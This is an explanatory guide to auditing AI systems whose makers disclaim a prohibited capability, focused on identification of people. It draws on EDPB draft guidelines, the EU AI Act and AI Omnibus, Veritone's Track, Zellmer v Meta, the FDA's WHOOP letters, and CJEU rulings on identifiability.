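# How to judge whether an AI system has a prohibited capability that its maker disclaims

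## What it means for a system to disclaim a capability

A maker disclaims a capability when it states that an AI system lacks an ability, does not do a named thing, or serves a different purpose. Such disclaimers appear in product names, manuals, contracts and technical documentation. They matter most when a law or policy forbids the ability, because a product that lacks it may fall outside the rule. An auditor has to check more than a disclaimer's wording, since the system may produce the forbidden result under another name.

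Suppose a clothes shop mounts a camera above its door. The vendor sells the camera as "anonymous counting" and promises in the manual that it stores no names. A screen beside the door shows "Welcome" to most people, but it shows returning visitors "Welcome back" and a discount on the shelf where they lingered last time. The promise about names is true, but the system does more than count people as they enter. It has to match each returning visitor to an earlier visit, so it tells visitors apart and treats them differently.

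### Four kinds of disclaimer

The vendor could defend this camera by giving the capability another name, by saying the camera isn't intended for the prohibited use, by pointing to safeguards that prevent that use, or by saying the camera lacks the capability. Sales material often doesn't distinguish between these defenses, but different evidence is relevant to each.

In a disclaimer by label, the maker accepts what the system does but disputes what to call it. A typical example is "This is detection, not recognition." In computer vision, detection means finding a face in a picture and recognition means matching it to an earlier face, so the disclaimer can be true. The auditor confirms it by showing that the output stays the same whoever stands at the door, and that the system keeps nothing from one visit that it could compare with the next. If the greeting reliably depends on who has walked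 in, the disclaimer is false. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, takes a similar approach to the label "anonymous". Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, state that organisations should not describe data as "anonymous", "de-identified" or "de-personalised" if the people in them are still identifiable.

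"Not designed for" is a statement about purpose. For example, Anthropic's *Vision*, the documentation for the image-reading functions of its Claude models, states that Claude can analyse general medical images but "is not designed to interpret complex diagnostic scans". This doesn't establish how well Claude would read such a scan. Design documents, sales decks and salespeople's advice to customers can confirm or refute a claim about intent, but the auditor needs a performance test to measure what the system can do. The EDPB cautions against relying on "lack of motivation" when judging whether somebody is reasonably likely to identify the people in a dataset, because motives are hard to establish and may change, and because identification can also happen by accident, through negligence or under outside pressure. Much the same reasoning applies to a vendor who sincerely never meant its camera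 to recognise anyone.

A maker that says its model refuses a request usually implies that the model could otherwise fulfil it. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4V, a safety report released with the image-reading model, describes a test of whether the model could identify people in photographs. OpenAI used public datasets for celebrities and politicians, and pictures of its own employees for private and semi-private individuals. It reported that it could steer the model to refuse such requests more than 98% of the time. A refusal does not prove the ability, however, since a maker may also add one because the model would otherwise put wrong names to strangers. To confirm a disclaimer that relies on refusals, an auditor has to establish that the model still refuses when requests are reworded or made in other languages, through the programming interface as well as the chat window, and for customers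 with special permissions. A workaround that reliably succeeds refutes the disclaimer. Contract terms are weaker than technical barriers. The European Data Protection Board does not equate a contractual ban with a legal prohibition and accepts such terms only as a complement to technical measures, since the parties can revise or ignore them.

Disclaimers by absence, such as "no names are stored", are often the easiest to check and the least likely to show that a system lacks the prohibited capability. An auditor can search the database, logs and network traffic for names, but even if a thorough search finds none, the system may be able to produce the forbidden result without them. In one of the EDPB's examples, several websites share no names, email addresses or IP addresses with an advertising company. They send it only the pages each visitor viewed and a pseudonym they derive from technical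 features of the visitor's device. The company uses the pseudonym to follow people across sites, profile them and choose their adverts, and the EDPB counts those people as identified or identifiable. An absence supports the maker's case when the prohibited result depends on what is missing. For instance, Anthropic states that Claude receives no metadata from the images users send. If so, Claude cannot read a photographer's position from the coordinates that many phones write into the file, though it might still work out the place from the picture.

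A single list can mix several kinds of disclaimer. Anthropic's documentation lists among Claude's limitations that it "cannot be used to name people in images" and refuses to do so. A few lines later, it states that Claude "cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated" and may be wrong if asked. "Cannot" describes a safeguard in the first entry and an inability in the second. The first entry also covers only naming, so it leaves open whether the model would match a stranger across two photographs.

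### What a capability is

In ordinary speech, a capability is something a system can do, but "can" is hard to define. A single attempt doesn't settle the matter, since a success may be luck and a failure may be due to poor conditions. Philosophers have long dealt with this by saying that a person can do X if she would succeed when she tried. Applied to AI, this means roughly that a model can do X if, under some choice of prompt, settings and tools, it reliably succeeds at X whenever its output is directed at X. Output is "directed at" X when doing X explains it better than a rival explanation, such as random guessing or the repetition of a memorised answer. The term doesn't imply that the model has a will or wishes.

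On this account, an auditor can test whether a system is doing X by checking that its output changes when something relevant to X changes and stays the same when something irrelevant does. At the shop door, the auditor can send in a stranger wearing the returning visitor's coat, and then the returning visitor in a different coat. If the returning visitor gets the discount and the stranger doesn't, the camera recognises people. If only the stranger gets it, the camera recognises coats, which may be enough to pick out a customer for one afternoon but will probably fail by next week.

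How reliable the system has to be depends on the harm. Under the EDPB's test, a technique can identify people if its results are accurate enough, and certain enough in the circumstances, for somebody to distinguish people and treat them differently. The results don't have to be perfectly accurate. In the EDPB's example, somebody uses data on a large organisation's staff to estimate salaries and succeeds for one employee, but can only guess which one. This is not effective enough to identify anybody. A technique that succeeds against only one person in a large dataset can still count if somebody can be confident enough in the result to act on it.

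A claim that a system lacks a capability can be true of the whole product but false of the model inside it, or the reverse. If a language model can name people but a flawless filter blocks those outputs, the model has the capability and the product doesn't. Conversely, a camera module may only turn each face into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar faces. The module can't recognize anyone by itself, but a product that connects it to a screen and a store of last month's embeddings can greet people it has seen before. The useful notion for an audit is therefore capability in substance, which means that the system, as deployed and with the access it has, can reliably produce the result the rule is concerned with, whatever its maker calls the function.

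The conditional account has trouble with a model trained so effectively that no prompt could get it to attempt X. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say the model had lost the ability. The account needs an amendment for this case, such as a requirement that some action leading to X is actually available to the model.

### Capability, tendency, use and safeguard

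What a system can do and what it tends to do are different quantities, as Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, put it informally. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, gave the difference a mathematical form. For a capability they use a standard curve from educational testing:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

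Here θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success. A tendency, which they call a propensity, can be too weak or too strong for a task, so its curve has two edges:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1. Their example is a system that prefers red and has to pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. A system that wrongly picks red may still be able to compare the two sums.

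Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured tendencies with deliberately easy questions, so that a wrong answer would reflect a tendency rather than a lack of skill. They found that capabilities and tendencies together predicted results better than either alone, which is some evidence that the two are worth measuring separately. They also warn that common tests of tendency mix it with capability or refusal mechanisms when the situations vary in difficulty. Auditors who test whether a system can identify people have the reverse problem, because a low score may mean that the system cannot recognise people or that it declines to.

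Use is what people do with the system. A shop's camera may be able to recognise returning visitors even if the shop has never switched on the personal greeting. A log of a thousand correct greetings to such visitors is strong evidence of the capability, whereas an empty log proves very little. A safeguard, such as a refusal, a filter or a contract term, stops the system from using an ability it still has. If the camera's software can match faces across weeks but a setting blocks matches older than a day, the setting is a safeguard, and the auditor will want to know who can change it.

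Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, providers have to consider a model's propensities and affordances as well as its capabilities, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Propensities include a tendency to make things up, and affordances are roughly what the model's tools and surroundings allow it to do.

### The vocabulary of identification

The EDPB defines identifying a person as distinguishing them from others in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. A name, a device number, or a combination of ordinary traits can identify someone.

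Singling out means picking one person out of a group by one or more attributes. The EDPB gives the example of live footage of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person in a black suit is walking a dog. That description singles out the person even if nobody knows who they are. Whether an attribute singles someone out depends heavily on context. *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2020) cites the example of a very common family name, which will not single out anyone in a whole country but may well single out one pupil in a classroom.

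Record isolation is a narrower, technical term for when a combination of attributes fits exactly one record in a dataset. Cohen and Nissim argue that not every isolation is singling out, because someone who has never seen the data can sometimes isolate a record by luck, such as by guessing a date of birth.

Linkage establishes that two records, images or accounts belong to the same person. The camera links two visits when it matches Friday's visitor to Tuesday's. Linked records do not always identify the person, but combining them may supply the extra attribute needed to do so.

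Inference means drawing a conclusion that the data do not state outright. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 in total. Internal reports show that it has six engineers, and that five of them form a team that costs €480,000. The sixth therefore earns €70,000, although neither source gives an individual salary. Somebody who reads that green is a popular colour may guess that Connor likes green, but this is a different kind of inference because it draws on general knowledge and not on data about Connor.

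Re-identification means identifying a person in data that was presumed anonymous. It often works by linking that data with auxiliary data, which is information from outside the dataset. For example, the shop's manager may be able to name "visitor 4,112" by comparing the camera's time stamps with card payments at the till.

### Why identification is the test case

Few of the other abilities that makers disclaim have been argued over in law for as long as identification. The EU's 1995 data protection directive already applied only to data about identifiable people. The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body set up by the directive, published opinions on the concept of personal data in 2007 and on anonymisation techniques in 2014. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive, kept the concept of identifiability and named singling out as a means of identification.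 The EU's Court of Justice has since ruled on what counts as identifiable, and the EDPB's 2026 draft revises the 2014 opinion. A rule against manipulation, by comparison, still lacks a settled test for whether someone has been manipulated.

Researchers can also measure identification, because there is usually a right answer. The woman at the door either is or is not the woman who came on Tuesday. The 2014 opinion cited a study of time-stamped locations without names, in which four locations were enough to single out 95% of the people. Cohen and Nissim set out to make claims of anonymisation mathematically falsifiable. The Working Party had concluded that k-anonymity, a method that makes each record look like at least k − 1 others, removes the risk of singling out, and that differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the output, may not. Cohen and Nissim proved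 that, under their definition, differential privacy protects against singling out and k-anonymity does not. Their definition models only part of the legal concept, so the proofs do not overturn the law, but they show that measurement can correct an official judgement about what a technique achieves.

The maker's own words still matter under some rules. If a rule forbids a result, the shop's camera breaks it by producing that result, however the vendor describes the camera. Other rules depend on the system's purpose. The EU's AI Act, for example, gives legal weight to the intended purpose, which is the use that a provider specifies in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation, so the vendor's descriptions count as evidence. The auditor has to establish when a judgment depends on the result rather than on the system's name or its maker's intention.

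## Working out what the rule forbids

An auditor has to read the rule before testing the system, because the same product can comply with one prohibition and break another. Some rules forbid a technique, such as facial recognition. Others restrict a kind of data, a purpose, an ability or an effect on people.

Suppose the vendor of the shop camera rebuilds it to match visitors by coat, build and hair, so that it never analyses a face. The vendor still sells it as "anonymous counting" and ships it with the "Welcome back" greeting switched off. Under five imaginary rules, this one camera would fare as follows:

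| What the rule turns on | Imaginary rule | Result for the camera | Evidence the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Shops may not use facial recognition | Complies | Code and design documents |
| Kind of data | Shops may not scan face geometry without consent | Complies | The data that the camera extracts and keeps |
| Purpose | Nobody may sell a system intended to recognise customers | Complies if the manual and the sales material both stick to counting | Manuals, advertisements, sales decks |
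| Ability | Nobody may sell a system that can recognise a returning customer | Breaks the rule if the matching is reliable | A test with strangers and returning visitors |
| Effect | Shops may not vary an offer because of an earlier visit | Complies until the shop switches the greeting on | Records of the offers that customers saw |

Rules often combine these elements. Some apply to the company that sells a system, some to the organisation that uses it, and some to both.

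### A banned technique

The rebuilt camera resembles Track, a real product from the American video analytics company Veritone. Track searches footage for people by body size, gender, hair, clothing, shoes and accessories. According to MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025), it can then assemble a timeline that follows one person across locations and video feeds. Police can add footage from body cameras, drones, YouTube and home doorbells. Track had 400 customers in 2025, including police departments and universities, and federal prosecutors had started using it in criminal investigations in August 2024.

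San Francisco and Oakland ban facial recognition almost completely, and Montana and Maine sharply limit police use of it. A law that names only facial recognition doesn't cover a tool that doesn't analyse faces, and Veritone bases its marketing on this distinction. Its product page refers to "human-like objects" and to AI models that "aren't biometric or facial recognition based". StateScoop (2024) reported that the company also advertised Track as a way to find suspects "without using biometric data".

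Veritone is open about why it built Track. Its chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, told MIT Technology Review that the company had wondered how it could help identify criminals "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". He added that Track also works when a face is hidden, and that he hopes it will exonerate people as well as catch "the bad guys". Jon Gacek, who runs the company's public-sector business, called it a "culling tool" for finding the important parts of a video, not a general surveillance tool. On this view, Track only speeds up what an officer could do by watching the footage for, say, a red backpack.

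The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) rejects that comparison. Its attorney Nathan Wessler said that Track creates an ability "that no cop ever had before", because police can now comb through footage they would never have bothered to watch. Somebody who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter presents the same profile every day, he said, and following that profile across many saved feeds is "pretty equivalent to face recognition". His colleague Jay Stanley said Track was the first product he had seen that made it feasible to track particular people broadly and at scale.

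Wessler's comparison is plausible for a person in a distinctive coat, but less so for a crowd in dark jackets. MIT Technology Review watched a demonstration and gave no error rates. It also couldn't confirm whether any police force was using Track in a place that bans facial recognition, so its headline's claim that police were skirting bans went somewhat beyond the evidence.

The claim that Track is "non-biometric" deserves more scrutiny than the claim that it is "not facial recognition". Wessler noted that laws rarely define biometric data clearly. The term usually covers lasting features, such as faces, gait and fingerprints, but not clothes, and body size falls in between. A Veritone spokesperson said that Track uses skin tone to tell people apart, although customers can't search by it. Skin tone and body size are features of the body, so whether Track is non-biometric depends on how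 the particular law defines biometric data.

Track was still on the market in 2026. Intel's *AI-Driven Video Analysis for Investigative Workflows* (2026), last updated in July, describes a product that connects vehicles, "appearances" and activities in recorded video across files, cameras and locations. Steelberg said in 2025 that live video was less than a year away, and Veritone already advertises "near real-time surveillance during public gatherings or protests" in a promotional text about vehicle tracking. Where a law treats live footage more strictly than recordings, the auditor should connect a live feed and time how long the results take.

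### A protected kind of data

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) protects certain data, whatever product they end up in. A private company must give written notice and get written permission before it collects a "biometric identifier". The law limits that term to retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry, and it excludes photographs.

Clayton Zellmer never had a Facebook account, but his friends uploaded photographs of him. He sued Facebook, now called Meta, over Tag Suggestions, a feature that proposed names for the friends in a user's pictures. Facebook detected each face, cropped it, and centred and scaled the crop. It then computed a "face signature", a string of numbers representing that image of the face, and compared it with stored "face templates" of the uploader's friends who had switched on face recognition. Facebook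 deleted the signature whether or not it found a match.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled for Meta in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nelson, 2024). The court held that data count as an identifier only if they are on the Illinois list and can identify a person. Zellmer had argued that being on the list was enough.

Actual use is not a third condition. Nelson relied on an earlier case, *Hazlitt v. Apple*, in which Apple argued that the face scans in its Photos app fell outside the law because Apple didn't use them to identify anyone. The court disagreed because the law covers data that could identify a person, even if the company never uses it that way. Under this reading, a company has a defence if its system can't identify people, but not if it merely doesn't use the system to do so.

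Meta made the second argument with a written declaration from one of its product managers. He stated that face signatures contain no information about a face's geometry, that nobody can reverse-engineer them, that Facebook doesn't store them, and that non-users therefore remain anonymous. Zellmer pointed out that the signatures could predict age and gender, that Facebook had turned on a "recognizable indicator" for faces, and that it recorded where in the photo each face appeared. Nelson found that none of this rebutted the declaration. Gender only halves the pool of candidates, and adding age doesn't narrow it to one person. The software had even matched Zellmer to a woman. The indicator showed only that a picture contained a usable face, and the coordinates gave only the face's size.

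The court therefore accepted Meta's disclaimer because of how the system worked, although the evidence was thin. It came from a Meta employee, and Zellmer offered no test of what the signatures could do. The law firm Mintz (2024) reads the opinion as resting partly on the fact that nobody could reverse-engineer a signature. Reversibility is a poor general test, because a system can match two strings of numbers without turning either back into a face, as Facebook's did whenever it recognised a friend. On the facts in the opinion, Zellmer stayed anonymous because Facebook had no template of him and deleted each signature at once. In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), which concerned people for whom Facebook had allegedly created templates, the same court had found the "very substantive harm" that the Illinois law targets.

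Nelson also limited the finding to "the record before us", so another company that relies on *Zellmer* will need evidence about its own system. He left open whether creating a signature and deleting it almost immediately amounts to collecting it. The Ninth Circuit is a federal court and, as Goldman (2024) points out in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, isn't ordinarily the leading authority on Illinois statutes. If other courts distinguish the case, the Illinois or US Supreme Court may have to settle the question.

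The Illinois law probably wouldn't cover Track either, though for a different reason. Meta's signatures failed the second condition, while Track would probably fail the first, because clothes, hair and body size aren't on the list. That would be true even if a tool could follow people flawlessly by those traits.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

How the EU's AI Act treats a system often depends on its intended purpose, which Article 3(12) takes from the provider's materials. Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose that the provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A shop that turns a counting camera into a recognition camera is misusing it in this sense, unless the vendor's materials offered recognition as a use.

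Article 5 of the EU AI Act lists the prohibited practices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says that the Act bans uses of technology, not the technology itself, and that practices involving general-purpose systems can also fall under the bans. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, adds that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment. An auditor therefore has to break each ban into its elements.

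The ban closest to facial recognition covers the use of "real-time" remote biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible places, with exceptions. The Act defines biometric identification as automated recognition of physical, physiological, behavioural or psychological features to establish someone's identity by comparing their biometric data with data about people in a database. A shop camera that recognised every face to offer discounts would fall outside this ban, though data protection law might still forbid it. Police who ran Track on last week's footage wouldn't be acting in real time. If they connected it to live cameras, they would have to argue that body size and clothing don't count as biometric data, or that Track doesn't establish identity.

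Another ban covers AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. In its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the European Commission interprets this as a ban on inferring emotions from biometric data, which includes behavioural characteristics such as typing rhythm. The ban therefore covers a program that infers an employee's anger from the way she types, but not one that infers it from the wording of her emails, though her manager may receive the same report from both. The maker of the email program could truthfully say that it doesn't perform emotion recognition in the Act's sense, but could not truthfully deny that it tells managers about their employees' moods. The Commission describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

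Effects also matter in Article 5, which bans certain manipulative techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour and that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A provider can therefore break the rule even if it meant well.

When a rule depends on a system's intended purpose, a provider can try to avoid it by writing in its terms of service that customers may not use the product in the regulated way. In paragraph 12 of its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission writes that "merely asserting" such an exclusion is insufficient if the provider's overall presentation, examples or product positioning provide for or promote the excluded use. If the provider's materials present a system as broadly applicable and don't consistently rule out high-risk uses, its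 intended purpose will include those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials.

The auditor should collect and read together everything the vendor has published or shown to customers, including demonstrations and the examples in the technical documentation. For the shop camera, a clause on page 40 of the contract that bans recognising customers wouldn't outweigh a sales video in which the screen greets a regular customer.

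Although its wording might suggest a wider reach, paragraph 12 concerns whether a system is high-risk, not whether a practice is banned under Article 5. The Act permits high-risk systems but subjects them to extra requirements. The paragraph's reasoning may be persuasive for a ban that depends on purpose, but the guidelines don't extend it to such bans. They are also non-binding, and the European Commission published them on 19 May 2026 as a draft for consultation. Before citing the paragraph, an auditor should check whether the Commission has adopted a final version and kept the wording. The duties for most high-risk systems don't apply until 2 December 2027.

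### When the design reveals the purpose

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also considers a product's intended use, but it treats the product's design as direct evidence of intent. In 2025 it applied this approach to WHOOP, a maker of wearable fitness trackers that had added a feature called Blood Pressure Insights to give users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. WHOOP argued that the feature wasn't a medical device because the company didn't intend it for diagnosing or treating disease, and US law exempts software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease.

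The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025) to WHOOP, dated 14 July, rejected this argument. Under US regulations, a company's statements, the design of its product or the way it distributes the product may show its intent. The FDA reasoned that blood pressure readings are "inherently associated" with diagnosing high and low blood pressure, whatever the packaging says. The feature displayed its estimate on a green, yellow and orange gauge that indicated a target range. WHOOP gave a daily range and midpoint instead of a real-time reading, but the FDA thought this made no relevant difference. The FDA had cleared other blood pressure monitors as medical devices even though their labels didn't mention diagnosis.

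The FDA considered WHOOP's disclaimers "insufficient to outweigh" what the product did by design. As evidence that they didn't work, the agency cited people who were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. Such use shows that customers ignored the disclaimers, but it is weaker evidence of what the company intended. The company's marketing was a more direct problem because its website had listed the feature as an example of "medical-grade health & performance insights".

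Neither WHOOP nor the FDA disputed that the feature produced estimates. WHOOP said it had trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and validated the results against clinical readings, and SGB Media (2026), a trade publisher, notes that the FDA hadn't questioned their accuracy. WHOOP and the FDA disagreed about what the estimates were for, so a performance test would not have settled the case.

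On 6 January 2026 the FDA updated its guidance on low-risk wellness products. SGB Media reports that the new version allows blood pressure measurements to escape regulation as medical devices if they serve only wellness purposes. On 17 June the FDA told WHOOP in its *Closeout Letter* (2026) that it didn't intend to enforce the device requirements against the feature "as modified". The letter cited both the new guidance and WHOOP's changes to the product and its labelling, so it doesn't show that the original disclaimers had been sufficient. Nor did the FDA declare that the feature wasn't a device, since under the guidance it doesn't examine whether low-risk wellness products are devices. An auditor who judged the feature in August 2025 and another who judged it in July 2026 would have had to apply different policies to different versions of the product.

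### A ban on purpose or foreseeable result

In July 2026 the AI Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

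A provider can break either prohibition in two ways. The first depends on purpose: nobody may sell a system whose intended purpose is to produce such material. The second applies even if the provider has no such intention. It has two conditions, and both must hold:

- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
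- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse that the provider has observed or that others have reported.

An image generator whose maker writes "not for intimate images" in the manual may avoid the first route, but the disclaimer offers little protection under the second. The auditor has to find out whether ordinary users can get the forbidden output repeatedly, since one freak image wouldn't establish a reproducible outcome, and then examine the safeguards. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that the ban also covers providers of general-purpose systems, not only purpose-built "nudifier" apps.

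A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses the system, breaks the rule only by using it in order to make the forbidden material. The recitals, which explain the law's reasoning, exclude accidental generation. They also allow a deployer to use a poorly protected image generator for lawful pictures, such as a holiday poster, even if the generator is illegal to sell. The recitals add that the ban shouldn't stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images.

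The European Union limited this two-part test to the new prohibitions. It doesn't apply to the older bans on emotion inference or biometric identification, so an auditor can't conclude that a camera violates those bans just because recognition is foreseeable and the safeguards are poor.

### Certainty and evasion

A serious argument for rules that follow labels and stated intent is that a maker can check its product against its own manual before launch, but can't foresee everything customers will do with a camera or an image generator. AlgorithmWatch (2026), an advocacy group that wants firm action against sexual deepfakes, made this point while lawmakers were drafting the Omnibus. It argued that holding a provider or deployer liable for "every conceivable use" would be a significant problem, and that the law should ban only systems that allow such deepfakes without reasonable safeguards.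 Penalties make fair notice more important, since companies should be able to find out what the law forbids before a regulator fines them.

When the FDA looked past the label in the WHOOP dispute, its warning letter "sent shivers" through an industry that relied on the exemption for wellness products, according to the law firm Orrick's *Will FDA's Warning Letter to WHOOP Put a Chill on Wearables?* (2025). In *Blood Pressure Rising*, Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025) called the FDA's approach aggressive. They noted that less than a month before the letter, the US health secretary, whose department includes the FDA, had told Congress he would like all Americans to use wearables. All these writers advise companies for a living, but the FDA changed its guidance within six months, which supports their complaint that the boundary was hard to predict.

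The main argument for judging a system by what it does is that makers control their own labels. If stated purpose decides whether a system is prohibited, a company can change its legal position by editing a brochure, without changing the product. Paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft, under which all the materials are read together, reduces this problem, but a careful company could still keep every document consistent and let customers discover the forbidden use themselves. A test of what the system does is much harder to avoid in this way.

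Track is not a clear case of evasion, because a company that designs a product to stay within the words of a law may simply be obeying it. Whether Track defeats the law's aim depends on why the legislature acted. MIT Technology Review traces the spread of these laws to wrongful arrests in which officers trusted face-matching algorithms too much, and to studies showing that such algorithms do worse on nonwhite faces. A tool that searches for coats might raise fewer or different concerns if a city wanted to prevent such errors, but it threatens much the same harm if the city wanted to stop police from following people around town. When a rule names only the technique, the auditor may need the law's preamble or legislative history to learn its aim.

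A test based on function can also clear a product that merely sounds forbidden. On a literal reading of the Illinois list, Meta might have lost, because it had processed a scan of Zellmer's face without his permission. It won because the court required an ability to identify. Nelson added that the court's reading would spare Meta a choice between abandoning key services and risking "perpetual liability".

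The weakness of functional rules is that somebody has to decide how much ability is too much. The Omnibus sets the threshold with the terms "reasonably foreseeable", "reproducible" and "adequate", which give a provider more notice than liability for any conceivable use but less than a list of banned techniques. The recitals tie adequate safeguards to the state of the art, so a filter that suffices this year may be too weak next year. Providers also had to comply before they had final guidance. The Swedish outlet Techkoll reported in *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) that the Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines as the ban took effect, and that the consultation runs until 8 January 2027.

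The case for function is strongest when the harm comes from the result and an outsider can reproduce that result with the product as sold. Intent is a better guide for a general tool whose harmful uses are rare or depend mostly on the customer. The Omnibus combines the two sensibly, although its value will depend on how regulators interpret "adequate". But an auditor can't choose between these approaches. If the rule forbids a technique that the camera doesn't use, the camera complies, and the auditor can record separately that it still recognises customers. Makers have less room for such a result under data protection law, where the test is whether someone can identify a person by means reasonably likely to be used, whatever the technique is called.

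## The legal test for singling out a person

The GDPR applies only to personal data, so it doesn't cover a company whose data are truly anonymous. That gives vendors a strong incentive to call their products anonymous. If an auditor finds that people are identifiable, a disclaimer such as "anonymous counting" is false. The system may still be legal, but the company needs a legal basis for handling the data and has to respect people's rights over them.

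### Article 4(1) and Recital 26

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an "identified or identifiable natural ...". Identification can be direct or indirect, for example through a name, an identification number, location data, an online identifier, or features of the person's physical, genetic, economic or social identity. On the plain reading in PANELFIT's *The GDPR Main Concepts*, a person is identifiable if somebody could distinguish them from the rest of a group, even if nobody has done so yet.

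Recital 26 limits "could" to all the means "reasonably likely to be used" by the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) or by another person. It gives singling out as an example of such a means. Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on objective factors, such as the cost and time of identification, the technology available at the time, and technological developments.

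The words "another person" caused a long argument. On an absolute reading, data are personal for everyone if anybody in the world could identify the people in them. On a relative reading, it depends on what a particular holder of the data can realistically do. The EU's Court of Justice has confirmed the relative reading, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The court reached that position over nine years and five main cases.

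### How the Court of Justice built the test

Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected when federal government websites stored their visitors' IP addresses. The addresses were dynamic, meaning that a visitor's internet provider assigned a new one for each connection, and only the provider knew which customer had used it. In *Breyer* (2016), the court held that one party need not hold all the information required to identify someone. After a cyberattack, German law allowed website operators to seek the provider's records through the authorities, so the addresses could be personal data for the websites too. The court added that a means of identification doesn't count if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

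*Scania* (2023) extended this reasoning to companies that supply data to others. Independent parts dealers wanted data from the truck maker Scania that included vehicle identification numbers. Each number identifies a truck, but the registration certificate also lists it with the holder's name. The court held that the number is personal data for a dealer who can reasonably link it to a person, and is then indirectly personal data for the manufacturer that supplies it. A company that cannot identify anyone from its data can therefore still be handling personal data if it gives the data to someone who can.

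The court decided the next two cases on the same day in March 2024. In *OC v Commission*, the EU's anti-fraud office had published a press release about a Greek scientist that didn't name her but mentioned her gender, her nationality, the size of her grant and her father's job at the university. A lower court thought she hadn't shown that readers could identify her, but the Court of Justice disagreed. Press releases are meant for journalists, including investigative journalists who are better at research than the average reader, so their skills count when deciding whether readers could identify her.

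The other case, *IAB Europe*, concerned a string of characters that an advertising trade association designed to record which kinds of tracking a web user has accepted. The string doesn't contain the user's name, but it is personal data if somebody can reasonably combine it with an identifier such as an IP address. The court found that this test was met even though the association couldn't combine them alone, because its members had to supply the missing information on request.

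*EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, concerned comments that the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected from people who lost money in the collapse of Banco Popular. The Board replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which didn't have the key. The court held that coded data of this kind may be anonymous for a recipient with no realistic way of identifying the commenters, so such data aren't automatically personal data for everybody.

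The agency still lost on the disputed point because it hadn't told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their comments. The court held that the duty to disclose recipients arises when an organisation collects the data. The agency knew who the commenters were then, so it didn't matter whether Deloitte could identify them later. A vendor that cites *SRB* only for the idea that coded data are anonymous to it omits the court's ruling on disclosure.

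### Whose view counts

The EDPB drew these rulings together in its draft Guidelines 02/2026, adopted on 7 July 2026. The consultation closed on 30 October, and the board doesn't appear to have adopted a final version yet. Sidley notes that a large part of such drafts usually remains unchanged after consultation, so an auditor can use the text but should cite it as a draft.

The first step is to decide whether the information relates to a person. It can do so through its content, as a medical record does, or through its purpose or effect. A taxi firm that collects the locations of its cars to plan better routes has data about cars, but the same data show when each driver takes a break. If the firm could treat a driver differently as a result, the data relate to the driver. Similarly, data from a system that a vendor says "only measures the shelf" may relate to a person through their effect,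 even if their content is only about the shelf.

The second question is whether the person is identified or identifiable. The answer can vary from one organisation to another, so the auditor first has to establish to whom the data are supposed to be anonymous. The company's own ability to identify people matters if it keeps the data for its own use, but almost anyone's ability might matter if it publishes them.

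When one organisation processes data on behalf of another, the EDPB judges whether the data are personal from the position of the organisation that gives the instructions, so a company can't avoid the test by outsourcing the work. In its example, an online retailer sends extracts from its customer records to an agency for analysis. The retailer can identify the customers, so the data are personal for the agency too, even if the agency can't identify them. If a hospital sends extracts from patient records to an independent research institute, the answer depends on whether the institute itself can identify the patients. This applies only if the extracts alone identify nobody, the institute sets its own aims and the data never come back to the hospital.

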